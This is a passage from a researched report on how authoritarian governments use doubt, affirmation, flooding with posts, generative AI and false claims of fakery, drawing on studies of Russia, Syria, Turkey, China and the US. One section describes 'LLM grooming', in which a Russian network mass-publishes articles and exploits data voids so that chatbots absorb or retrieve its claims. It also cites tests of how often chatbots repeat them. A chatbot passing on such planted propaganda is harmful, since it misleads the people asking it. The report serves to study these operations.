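General trust in the media did not change. In a separate survey experiment on Russians, broad statements about the dangers of disinformation did lower it. The difference may be that a single exposed fake or accusation of fakery is too specific to make people cynical about all news.

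### Doubt as an excuse

In King's College London's *'Fake news' a powerful propaganda tool for authoritarian leaders* (2024), Alyukov says that "an avalanche of opposing claims" makes citizens less able to assign responsibility. Contradictory posts might confuse people, in which case the undecided should have shifted most, or everyone should have shifted equally. Doubt might instead give people an excuse not to judge. Critics would have the most use for such an excuse, because blaming the government in wartime Russia can lead to quarrels or prosecution, and can feel like betraying the country.

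The results fit the explanation that people are given an excuse better than the explanation that they are confused. Bayes's rule alone also has trouble explaining them, since people who already presume a government guilty should mostly stay convinced when the evidence becomes less clear. Putin's supporters changed their credibility ratings in response to more of the debunkings than critics did, which counts against the possibility that critics are simply more open to new information than loyalists.

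Alyukov and Zavadskaya call the excuse a tentative reading, and caution is warranted. None of their registered hypotheses predicted that only critics would shift, and they did not ask about fear or discomfort. Debunking also had no detectable effect on how much people blamed Russia, Ukraine or the West. Some participants may have agreed that the war was complicated and still blamed whomever they blamed before.

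Critics might also have hidden their views when answering the survey. Alyukov and Zavadskaya looked for signs of this and found none. Critical posts did not lead more people to give the safe answer than friendly posts did, and they did not make people more likely to declare support for the ruling party.

The experiment measured the effect of reading posts once from an unknown channel, where the debunkings had slightly more "thumbs up" reactions than the news. State television repeats its message every day with much more emotion, so its effect could be larger. The participants were also unusual: 61 percent had some university education, compared with about 26 percent in the census, and 93 percent lived in cities. Someone who says in a survey that a war is complicated may also still join a protest.

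The idea that doubt can serve as an excuse comes from the political scientist Lisa Wedeen's research on Syria. She was in Damascus when the uprising against Bashar al-Asad began in March 2011 and stayed until late May, then continued her fieldwork among Syrians in Lebanon, Turkey, Europe and the United States, and remotely with people still in Syria. Wedeen argues in *Authoritarian Apprehensions* (2019) that the regime took advantage of an internet that carried too much information too fast, and that the resulting uncertainty sorted some Syrians into closed camps of like-minded people and gave others "alibis for non-judgment".

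*On Uncertainty* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2018), the abstract of a lecture by Wedeen, attributes the uncertainty to the growing number of sites distributing news, the ease of doctoring digital photos, and rival camps competing to express moral outrage. Each catastrophe also displaced the last before people could establish what had happened. The regime could benefit from these conditions without having created them.

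Wedeen finds the excuse mainly among what she calls the ambivalent middle, people who wavered between wanting reform and fearing disorder. In the Russian experiment, people who were undecided about Putin did not shift, but this does not necessarily contradict her, because the two groups may differ. A Syrian who wanted reform but feared chaos might well have told a pollster that she disapproved of the president, which would make her a critic by the Russian experiment's categories.

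Fieldwork of this kind has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of doubt from the effects of violence or hope. MERIP's *Ambivalence and Desire in Revolutionary Syria* (2020), a review of Wedeen's book, stresses another of her explanations, that the silent majority stayed quiet because it longed for a good life. Wedeen also describes Syrians who knew the regime was incorrigibly corrupt and still worked within its institutions. They didn't doubt the facts, so removing doubt would not have been enough to make them act.

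### Cynicism and silence in Russia

Russian cynicism is older than Putin's government. *Russia's spiral of cynicism* (Shields, 2021) traces it partly to the late Soviet Union, where people marched with official signs without caring what was on them. They also avoided dissidents, who seemed to them to take a dead ideology too seriously. The 1990s then brought hyperinflation, a poverty rate of 25 percent and a male life expectancy below 60. Russians came to admire people who could manage without the state, and to understand political freedom as freedom from politics.

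One of Shields's friends liked Putin but knew that "he fills his pockets with our money". The friend agreed with the opposition leader Alexei Navalny about corruption and bad roads but did not trust him either. Shields argues that this attitude protects the government, because people who suspect the motives of every alternative see no point in protesting.

Shields also interviewed 24 people from the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia after they had watched items from state television. According to the abstract in ScienceGate's *Communist and Post-Communist Studies*, he proposes that propaganda which fails to convince viewers can still reinforce their existing cynicism. That would help to explain the cynicism that Zakharov takes as given. Russians became cynical largely by living through the collapse of one system and the disappointments of the next, and poor propaganda then confirmed their view.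 But 24 interviews can only suggest such a mechanism, and can't show that anyone became more cynical after watching.

The Public Sociology Laboratory, a research group, interviewed nearly 200 Russians in the first four months of the full-scale invasion. Alyukov reports in *Divided Nation* that very few of them believed state media blindly, and that most agreed it manipulated people's view of the war. Supporters of the invasion often said so too, but disagreed with opponents about whether the manipulation was justified.

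The interviewees also said they had stopped talking about politics. After a few failed attempts to persuade friends and relatives, most decided that the other person was repeating propaganda and that further argument was useless. Some could list the clichés they expected to hear. In Chen and colleagues' model of rumours, doubt endangers a regime if it leads people to exchange views, and these Russians had stopped doing so. Fear contributed too, since government supporters were reporting fellow citizens to the authorities in large numbers.

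In a second study, the same group followed Russians who did not oppose the war through its first nine months. Many began by reading both state and independent sources, because they wanted to know what was happening and could see that state media was biased. The contradictions and constant talk of "fakes" made them uncomfortable. People with little interest in politics then cut down on news or gave it up. People with more interest went back to state sources, which they often admitted were unreliable, because they found independent reporting biased too.

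### Supporters who see the bias and trust the channel anyway

The return of politically engaged people to state media is hard to reconcile with theories that such regimes rely mainly on doubt. Shirikov (2022), in *Rethinking Propaganda*, argues that a popular ruler has less need to persuade, frighten or confuse people than to keep the supporters he has. He can keep them with affirmation propaganda, which wins trust by confirming what its audience already believes and values. In Russia it dwells on the humiliations of the 1990s, victory in the Second World War and the hostility of the West. It gives viewers comfort and a sense of dignity.

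Shirikov tested this with three surveys. The largest was an online quiz in May and June 2020, advertised on Facebook as a test of how well people could detect false news. His analysis covers 15,637 Russians, who made 266,885 judgements about whether headlines were true. (JOP Blog's *Propaganda That Sells*, Shirikov's summary of the later published article, gives over 22,000 participants.) He also surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,608 adults in 2019 and an online panel of 2,100 in 2020.

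In the quiz, Putin's supporters were 11 percentage points more likely than his critics to believe headlines that flattered Russia or criticised the West and Ukraine, and 18 points less likely to believe headlines that did the opposite. Only 16 percent of his supporters believed a true report that Putin had signed a law giving himself lifelong immunity from prosecution.

Putin's supporters did not accept every invented story that suited the government. 73 percent of them believed that California had banned the words "husband" and "wife" to support same-sex marriage, but only 23 percent believed that Pope Francis had given Putin a medal that is awarded once in a hundred years. Only the first story matched something they already felt strongly about. Most of them believed it from a headline alone, which suggests that realistic pictures would add little for an audience that already wants to believe.

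Shirikov also showed people the same headlines under the logo of either a state or an independent outlet, chosen at random. Supporters were 2 to 3 points more likely to believe a headline under a state logo. This effect is small compared with the 11- and 18-point gaps, so a story's content seems to have mattered much more than who published it. Among Putin's strongest supporters, the state logo did not make headlines critical of Russia more believable. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it suggests that a state channel may lose credibility with loyal viewers if it reports more bad news. If so, Carter and Carter's "honest propaganda", which admits some failures to win trust, would also lose some trust among those viewers.

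In the online panel, 58 percent of supporters said that Channel One was not independent of the authorities. Of those, 89 percent still called its coverage mostly accurate, and 53 percent named it among the outlets they trusted most. This helps to reconcile Shirikov's results with the wartime interviews, because a viewer can believe that a channel serves the government, and even manipulates people, and still think its coverage is broadly right.

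One of Shirikov's comparisons also fits the theory of cynicism. Among supporters who thought Channel One accurate, 5.4 percent trusted at least one independent outlet, compared with 6.6 percent of those who said it often published false information. Trust was low in both groups even though almost 60 percent of all supporters knew of some independent outlets. Shirikov takes this to mean that supporters don't see independent media as a better alternative. But the theory of cynicism also predicts that people who catch their own side lying will not trust the other side more as a result.

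All three surveys predate the full-scale invasion. *Can Russians Learn to Recognize Propaganda?* (2024), a memo by Anton Shirikov and Georgiy Syunyaev for the academic network PONARS Eurasia, describes their attempt in the autumn of 2023 to make Russians more critical of state television. They asked more than 2,000 participants to count how often broadcasts mentioned Russia, its officials and other countries favorably or unfavorably, because telling people to distrust the news would have looked like political interference. Some watched only the arts channel Kultura, some also watched the state channel Rossiya-1, and some compared Rossiya-1 with RTVI, a more balanced private channel.

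People who analysed Rossiya-1 noticed its bias and remembered it weeks later, but did not become more sceptical of the channel. In fact, more of them watched it for news, 77 or 78 percent compared with 72 percent of those who had seen only Kultura. Comparing Rossiya-1 with RTVI did broaden some people's sources of news. By the end, 23 percent of those who had made the comparison were getting news from RTVI, compared with 9 percent in the other groups.

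Participants who analysed the news channels also became more worried about the war and less approving of the authorities, but only if they already disapproved of Putin or used independent media. Putin's supporters noticed the same bias but did not change their news habits, and only his critics became more interested in RTVI.

### Party loyalty and television in Turkey

Turkey holds competitive elections, but companies friendly to the government control about 90 percent of its media. In *Authoritarians Do It Better?*, Andı, Çarkoğlu and colleagues (2025) studied the May 2023 elections, in which President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan kept power despite high inflation and a slow response to two earthquakes. Between August and October that year, they interviewed 1,529 people of voting age face to face and asked them how close to the truth six campaign claims were. Fact checkers had refuted some of them,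 while others were partly true or impossible to settle.

| Claim | Aimed at | Near the truth (%) | Far from the truth (%) | In the middle or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposition supports the LGBT community | Opposition | 34.0 | 25.6 | 40.4 |
| The opposition collaborates with a terrorist organisation | Opposition | 24.7 | 35.5 | 39.7 |
| The opposition collaborates with the "imperialist colonial order" | Opposition | 23.2 | 31.9 | 44.9 |
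| The Central Bank has squandered 128 billion dollars | Government | 39.8 | 23.0 | 37.2 |
| The government worked with FETÖ, the group it blames for the 2016 coup attempt | Government | 32.2 | 28.1 | 39.7 |
| Russia is behind montages, deepfakes and tapes that discredit opposition politicians | Government | 16.2 | 23.0 | 60.8 |

People mostly believed what suited their party. On a scale from 0 to 1, government voters rated claims against the opposition 0.15 higher than otherwise similar people did, and opposition voters rated claims against the government 0.13 higher. Television, the most popular source of political news, was the next most important factor, and even opposition supporters often saw pro-government channels. Viewers of those channels rated claims against the government 0.06 lower, while viewers of opposition channels rated them 0.07 higher.

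The role of television is less clear for claims against the opposition. Once Andı and colleagues took party and ideology into account, people who watched pro-government channels were not reliably more likely to believe these claims, although readers of pro-government newspapers were. A single survey also can't show whether the media changed anyone's mind, since some people may have chosen a channel because they already agreed with it.

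Social media use had little overall connection with belief, but the heaviest users tended to be more doubtful about claims from both sides. *Why Misinformation Thrives in Autocracies*, a summary by Bocskay, one of the researchers, suggests that they may be better at judging what they find online. They may equally have learned to dismiss everything, and the survey can't distinguish careful scepticism from cynicism.

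The table also shows a good deal of uncertainty. Between 37 and 61 percent of respondents placed a claim in the middle or gave no answer, and the share was largest for the claim about Russia and deepfakes. Some may have known nothing about the claim, or preferred not to discuss it with a stranger at the door. Still, the survey does not show a country where everyone believes one side's story.

*Misperceptions and Demand for Democracy under Authoritarianism*, which reports experiments around the same elections, provides further evidence of sincere false belief. It finds that voters, particularly government supporters, underestimated how far democracy and media freedom had eroded in Turkey. That is close to what Guriev and Treisman would expect of a public that a ruler has deceived.

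### One message, different audiences

In Russia, the accounts of doubt and belief largely describe different people. Loyalists get affirmation and remain loyal even when they notice the bias, while critics get reasons to put off judgement. The two experiments from autumn 2023 support this division, because critics were the people whose responses changed in both. In one, contradictory posts made them more willing to say that the war was too complicated. In the other, looking carefully at the news made them more worried about the war.

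The division isn't complete, because loyalists use doubt too. The pensioner who called the Bucha killings fake did not doubt his own side, and he used the language of fact checking to protect what he believed. A single pro-government debunking can therefore let a loyalist dismiss an unwelcome report and let a critic decide that the facts will never be clear, without the government needing to know which of them is reading.

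People with little interest in politics fit neither description well. The wartime interviews suggest that contradictions lead them to stop following the news, much as Wedeen's account would predict. Yet Alyukov and Zavadskaya found no effect among the undecided. Their participants were fairly engaged, and 44 percent said they actively followed the news, so the survey may have missed many of the people who had already stopped.

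Where a ruler has a loyal majority, belief probably does more than doubt to keep him in power. Doubt may still matter a great deal, because protests depend on his critics. None of this research measured whether doubt kept anyone from protesting, and Talgatova concludes that the long-term effects of information control on public opinion remain unsettled. If loyalty declined, both independent news and manufactured doubt could influence more people, so the government would have more reason to spread doubt.

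## Burying news under volume, before and after generative AI

A government can keep people from seeing bad news by making it slightly harder to find, or by making other things easier to find. It then does not have to persuade or confuse those people. The political scientist Margaret Roberts worked out how this happens from research on China, years before generative AI.

### Fear, friction and flooding

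Roberts's *Censored* (2018) divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment for sharing or reading forbidden material. Friction makes the material slower or more awkward to reach, for example by blocking a website that people can still open with special software. Flooding surrounds the forbidden material with other material that takes less effort to find. Roberts considers how much time and trouble it takes to get information. Most people have far more to read than time to read it, so a small change in that effort can decide what they read.

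Google's decline in China shows how well friction can work. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, and the government responded by blocking the uncensored site and slowing Google's other services. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013. Roberts (2014) reports in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* that most of the young Gmail users she interviewed had switched to Chinese providers, and that many did not know the government had caused the delays. A minority knew and kept using Google as a protest.

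People who notice censorship often react against it. *Censored* compares similar bloggers who had written similar posts, where censors had deleted one post and left the other. The bloggers whose posts were deleted were more likely to keep writing about the subject. In another experiment, readers who reached a page saying an article was blocked were more likely to keep looking for its topic and less likely to support internet regulation afterwards. Sudden blocking can also teach people to get around censorship in general. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that people who learned to evade a new block could then also read material the government had censored for years. Roberts explains in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that they studied China's block on Instagram.

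Flooding avoids most of these reactions because it removes nothing. Deleting a post angers its author and sometimes leaves an error page. Flooding leaves the post up, surrounded by what looks like ordinary chatter, and readers who never reach it have nothing to complain about. Flooding is also useful in a crisis, when people want news badly enough that friction alone no longer stops them.

### The 448 million posts

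In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a county-level district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 social media posts from the emails. Chinese internet users call the writers of such posts the "50-cent party", after a rumour about their pay, but King and colleagues found no evidence of payment. Government offices and their employees had written over 99 percent of the posts, probably as part of their normal jobs, and had emailed copies to the propaganda office to claim credit.

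King and colleagues hand-coded a random sample of 200 posts and found none in which these writers argued with critics of the government, although nearly all journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had believed that they did. Across the whole archive, about 80 percent of the posts were what King and colleagues call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, tributes to revolutionary martyrs and encouragement to work hard. Another 14 percent praised the government or made suggestions without disputing anything. In Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, King gave "What a beautiful day it is today" as a typical example.

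The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 appeared around Tomb Sweeping Day, a holiday with a history of protest. Another 1,100 followed riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang. The district office circulated an email about the riots at 5.30 that afternoon, and by 8 it had reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts about local economic development and other subjects.

King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people from events that might lead to protests. The holiday bursts are weak evidence for this, since any propaganda office would write about martyrs on a day for honouring the dead. The Shanshan burst is stronger evidence, because a riot gives no obvious reason to post about economic development. King and colleagues could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

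Their national estimate comes from scaling up the archive in steps:

- The archive contains 30,215 posts from a single year. The district had 1,031 accounts on the microblog Weibo that seemed to exist only for this work, and 202 of them appear in the archive. Multiplying the posts by 1,031/202 gives 154,216 for the district.
- That is 0.531 posts per internet user. Applying the same rate to the whole of Jiangxi province gives 10.65 million.
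- Scaling from the province to China's 618 million internet users gives 448 million posts in 2013.

The calculation uses about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi in the second step but 14.68 million in the third. Using either number in both steps would give a national total of about 328 million. All of these totals assume that Zhanggong is typical. King and colleagues checked the content of posts elsewhere by looking at suspected 50-cent accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties, and 64 percent of those accounts' posts were cheerleading. They also asked the owners of suspected accounts, in private messages, whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for the work. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known 50-cent writers and 19 percent of other users.

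The 448 million posts were a small part of Chinese social media. Just over half went on government websites, where they made up a large share of the comments. The other 212 million were roughly 1 in 380 of the about 80 billion posts on commercial platforms. (King and colleagues give 1 in 178, which matches the ratio for all 448 million.) At that rate, the posts could bury a story only if many of them appeared at once where people were discussing it.

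This distraction differs from manufactured doubt, because a post about revolutionary martyrs gives nobody a reason to disbelieve a report of a riot. Distraction suits a government that wants to know what its citizens think. King and colleagues argue that China's leaders tolerate criticism online partly because it helps them judge local officials, and that burying complaints under counter-arguments would spoil that information.

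Flooding can also create doubt if the added material is about the same event. Conflicting explanations of an explosion, for example, make it harder to understand what happened, whereas posts on other subjects make news of it harder to find. Roberts's definition of flooding, as given in New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"*, covers both effects, since the added information may "distract, confuse, or dilute".

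### Which steps AI made cheap

All this used to take a lot of people. King and colleagues looked for signs of automation in the Chinese posts and concluded that a person had written each one. At its peak, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which targeted the 2016 American election, had a team of 400 producing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Running such a campaign means writing the material, translating it, adding pictures or video, inventing people to post it, posting it, and getting others to see it. AI has cut the cost of some of these steps much more than others.

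The best measurements of the change in writing come from a study of DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. The paper, *Generative Propaganda* (2025) by Morgan Wack and colleagues, shares its main title with the study of Taiwan and India. Until September 2023 the site copied articles word for word from a few outlets, mainly the Russian state broadcaster RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one about an article's cynical tone toward the American government and NATO.

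Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to generative AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. It drew on a wider range of sources because the model could translate Russian articles and give mainstream ones the slant the operators wanted. Wack and colleagues also report a greater variety of topics, but their measure rose from 0.29 to 0.45 because individual articles mixed more topics, which is not quite the same as the site covering more topics.

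In a test of persuasion, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) had reported an earlier experiment in which GPT-3 could match real propaganda in some conditions if a person edited the instructions or picked the best results.

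The figure of 2.4 is hard to turn into a saving because Wack and colleagues do not know what the operation spent, and something else may have changed inside it at the same time. Before it used AI, the site had also been copying and pasting its articles, which costs almost nothing. AI let it adapt stolen articles and hide where they came from. The extra volume served to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that its few invented stories would seem believable, rather than to bury news. One of those stories, about yachts that President Zelensky had supposedly bought, spread to tens of thousands of social media accounts, including those of members of Congress.

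Variety may matter more than volume when a campaign floods people with posts. A hundred identical posts are easy to spot as a campaign, but a language model can reword the same message a hundred ways. Researchers call the result AIPasta, after "copypasta", the older practice of reposting identical text. *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp and colleagues' study of Taiwan and India, draws on 55 interviews with 72 people, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Campaigns in India still paid people to post, because labour was cheap, but used AI to vary the wording. One influencer said that ChatGPT gave captions more variety than a hired writer would, and that fact-checkers notice a campaign whose captions are too alike.

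Copypasta campaigns exploit what *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after seeing it several times. Rewording the posts may also give the impression that many people independently agree. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake AI-paraphrased posts ("AIPasta") for a real consensus than to mistake copied posts for one. Paraphrasing could therefore make a government's posts harder to tell from public opinion, and its flooding even less visible than it was in Zhanggong.

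AI has also made translation cheap. Taiwanese fact-checkers used to recognise mainland Chinese campaigns by mistakes in converting simplified characters to the traditional ones used in Taiwan, but AI removes many of those mistakes. The founder of Taiwan AI Labs found accounts arguing in Chinese on a local forum and in fluent English in American discussions at the same time. Cheap translation mainly helps campaigns aimed at foreign audiences. It is less useful to a government addressing its own citizens, unless they speak many languages, as in India.

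Forgers could already make realistic pictures with ordinary editing software before generative AI, so Daepp and colleagues consider realism less important than the ease of turning text into video. Taiwanese content farms, which attract large audiences to sell advertising or access to those audiences, had begun to do this. Video is harder to check because most video platforms have no tool for finding where a clip first appeared, and most of the fact-checkers still published their findings as text.

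Inventing a name and a biography is now trivial, but keeping an account anonymous is harder. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer fake voices made with ElevenLabs software after the company introduced a $1 monthly fee. The fee itself was too small to deter many people, but paying it linked users to a payment account in their name.

Software can also do the posting. *Manufacturing Deceit* (Saab, 2024) describes a fully automated Russian-language network of 130 Telegram channels and 13 websites that reposted political news and used AI to generate "arbitrary noise". Flooding of this kind probably costs very little, but the network reached only about 50,000 people a month, or roughly 350 for each channel or site.

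### Governments that use AI openly

Officials often use AI openly. For *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) interviewed 93 people about how political elites use generative AI in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, where democracy has weakened. Local political, economic and social conditions affected adoption more than the technology's capabilities did. Elites mostly added AI to methods they already used, such as bots and crudely edited videos. If these findings are right, cheaper fakes will not have the same effect everywhere, and a government that had no use for burying news under volume before is unlikely to start because it became cheaper.

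In India, many of the creators Daepp and colleagues interviewed made their use of AI obvious because they feared defamation cases or wanted to protect their reputations. One consultant deliberately made a picture of a politician look like a cartoon, and said that viewers who liked its message did not care whether it was real. A government that controls the courts and owns the channel would have less to fear from hiding its use of AI.

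The United States government has published AI-made images under its own name. In January 2026 the account of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The official White House account then posted a realistic altered version in which she was crying, according to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026). When people objected, a White House communications official replied that "the memes will continue". David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, thought the White House was calling the picture a meme to pass it off as a joke and avoid criticism. He found the picture's purpose more ambiguous than that of the White House's earlier, cartoonish posts.

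One altered picture does not bury the news, and the original was already public. People across the political spectrum were also sharing AI-edited images at the time, after federal officers had shot two people dead in Minneapolis. But the case shows that a government with its own audience can spread an altered picture without fake accounts or a network of websites. The White House also did not need to deceive everyone. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who praised its approach, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the picture as a meme, while their grandparents might think it looked real and ask about it.

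### Text written for chatbots

Some campaigns may now be trying to reach people through chatbots rather than directly. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Chatbots might absorb the articles in training or find them when they search the web. The project calls this practice LLM grooming, after large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

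Researchers disagree about whether it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts about pro-Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and found little evidence of grooming. According to UTS (2025), 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

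The choice of questions may explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. NewsGuard asked about claims the network had been spreading, and few reliable sources may have covered some of them. Both tests are small and date from 2025, so neither percentage describes the chatbots of late 2026.

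The tactic can still do harm because a propagandist can create a data void. If a campaign invents a story with distinctive names and repeats it on enough obscure sites, a search for those names will find little else. Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, a Russian operation, have reached chatbots in this way, perhaps without anyone intending it. Volume is unlikely to have the same effect when many reliable outlets have covered an event, because a chatbot that can find their reports may ignore less reliable ones, however numerous.

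A government could also create a data void at home by blocking or closing independent outlets. State media might then be almost the only source on a local protest in the local language, and even a chatbot designed to answer accurately would have little else to draw on. Neither test covered this situation, which could matter a great deal as more people ask chatbots what is true.

### Whether attention was always the limit

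The main objection to these concerns is that people who want false stories have always been able to find plenty, and a new one has to compete for the same few hours of attention. On this view, AI has lowered the cost of producing propaganda, which was already low, but not the higher cost of getting people to look at it. The Telegram network with 350 readers per outlet fits this objection well, as do the covert campaigns that Graphika and OpenAI investigated.

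A government that already floods a forum with posts gains less and less from each extra one. Suppose 500 posts on a forum discuss a riot, and a visitor reads 20 posts at random. If officials add 1,100 posts on other subjects, about 6 of the 20 will be about the riot. If they add another 1,100, the number falls only to about 4. To bring it below 1, they would have to add more than 9,500 posts in total. Real platforms also don't show posts at random. Most favour posts that get a reaction, and posts like "I love China" seldom get one.

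But the objection is much stronger against persuasion than against flooding. Flooding works because attention is scarce. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, told Daepp and colleagues that the campaigns there were "crowding out" democratic discussion, and compared them to attacks that disable a website by sending it too many requests. The added posts don't have to convince or even interest anyone, as long as they take up space that other posts would have had. They still have to appear in the same feed, search results or comment thread as the news, so flooding needs some distribution.

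AI might also produce distractions that people want to look at. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) argue in *Slopaganda* that people overloaded with information pick out what is alarming or emotional, whether or not it is relevant, and that AI can supply an endless stream of threatening content tailored to each reader. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how repeated exposure to such content combines with other influences on belief. A frightening story is also riskier for a ruler than a tribute to martyrs, because frightened people may ask what the government is doing about the threat.

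Distribution is also for sale. Daepp and colleagues found a large grey market in which political campaigns hire influencers, pay content farms to post for them, or send messages directly through encrypted apps. The quality of these services varies. One interviewee hired accounts to comment in her favour, then discovered that they had earlier posted for the party she opposed. Many governments don't need this market at home because they have broadcasters, official websites and influence over the platforms.

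Platforms can also use AI against floods. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, held workshops with 43 online safety experts, who expected attackers to pull ahead at first and defenders to catch up later. That prediction depends on defenders being free to act. Roberts explains in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* that social media companies in China employ the censors and the government directs what they remove. Better detection there would help the state find its critics' campaigns while leaving its own in place.

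A state with a large staff and a captive audience may therefore gain little from extra volume, but it could gain speed and secrecy. Zhanggong's officials took up to two and a half hours to produce a few hundred posts after the Shanshan riots. A language model could write them in minutes, before most people had heard the news. The Zhanggong operation became public through leaked emails, because employees of more than 200 offices had to send their posts to one address. A handful of people using a model would leave fewer emails to leak, although a commercial AI provider might notice what they were doing, as OpenAI has.

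AI could help even more with a flood of posts meant to create doubt. An official can write "I love China" in seconds without knowing anything about the riot. A false account of the riot has to fit the place, the time and the pictures people have already seen, and a campaign of doubt needs several such accounts that contradict one another. Russia's conflicting accounts of the MH17 disaster came out over several days, but a model can now write and illustrate a dozen in an afternoon. The propaganda operation DC Weekly used AI to produce articles in bulk without making them less convincing, but they were written for foreign readers and weren't meant to confuse them about a single event.

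## Calling real footage fake

A government facing damaging footage can say that a computer made it, without having to generate or distribute anything itself. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned of this in 2019, when deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened, were still new. Until then, somebody caught on video could hardly deny what the video showed. They argued that once people know recordings can be fabricated, a guilty person can call a genuine one fake and hope to escape the consequences. They named this benefit the liar's dividend.

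The liar's dividend is the benefit of falsely calling real footage fake. A politician who correctly identifies a forgery does not receive it, although the public may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

### Two ways for the lie to work

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two ways a false claim of fakery can help a politician. The first is by raising uncertainty. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012" and that people should be patient. Bashar al-Assad dismissed an Amnesty International report on Syria by saying, "You can forge anything these days." Neither statement requires the audience to accept another version of events.

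The second route is to rally supporters against an enemy. When tapes emerged of Jim Fouts, an American mayor, insulting women and Black people, he called them "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of using them to hijack a ceremony for Martin Luther King. Experts had confirmed that the tapes were real. Such a claim gives supporters somebody to be angry with and a reason to ignore the evidence.

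How much a denial helps a guilty government depends partly on how common people think fakes are. In the earlier example, a video of police killing a protester left a citizen 94 percent sure of the killing if fakes were rare, but only 46 percent sure if they were common. Suppose innocent governments call such a video fake 95 percent of the time, guilty ones do so 60 percent of the time, and the rest stay silent. If fakes are rare, the citizen ends up 92 percent sure after a denial and 99 percent sure after silence, so a guilty government gains little by lying. If fakes are common, the citizen ends up 35 percent sure after a denial and 87 percent sure after silence.

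If every guilty government learned to deny everything, a denial would carry no information, and the citizen would go back to being 46 percent sure. A guilty government would still be much better off denying than confessing.

### Five experiments on Americans

Schiff and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, before today's video generators existed. Participants either watched a clip or read a text report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. They then read a response the researchers had written for the politician, which either stressed how much misinformation there is or blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, a control group read no response.

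Participants then rated how willing they were to support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate money. The table gives the change in support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. In October 2021 the comparison was with an apology instead.

| Fieldwork | Participants | Form of the scandal | Claim that raises uncertainty | Claim that rallies supporters |
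|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,503 | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| | | Video | No clear change | No clear change |
| Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | +0.08 (borderline) | Support rose |
| October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | +0.10 (against an apology) | Not tested |
| November 2022 | 4,432 | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| | | Video | No clear change | +0.14 |
| November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Support rose | Support rose |

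The effects are modest, but each came from a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read about the scandal with no response to it said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read either false claim.

Both claims worked across party lines, though Schiff and colleagues had expected the uncertainty claim to work best on independents and the rallying claim on members of the politician's own party. The rallying claim raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing one. Opponents mostly moved from strongly rejecting the politician to simply rejecting them. That wins few votes in a democracy, but it might be enough for a ruler who only needs opponents to stay at home.

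Against video, the lie worked in only one of four tests, the rallying claim in November 2022. By then only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in the first experiment. But Schiff and colleagues also ran the November experiment just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and recruited participants through a different survey company. They could not tell which of these differences mattered.

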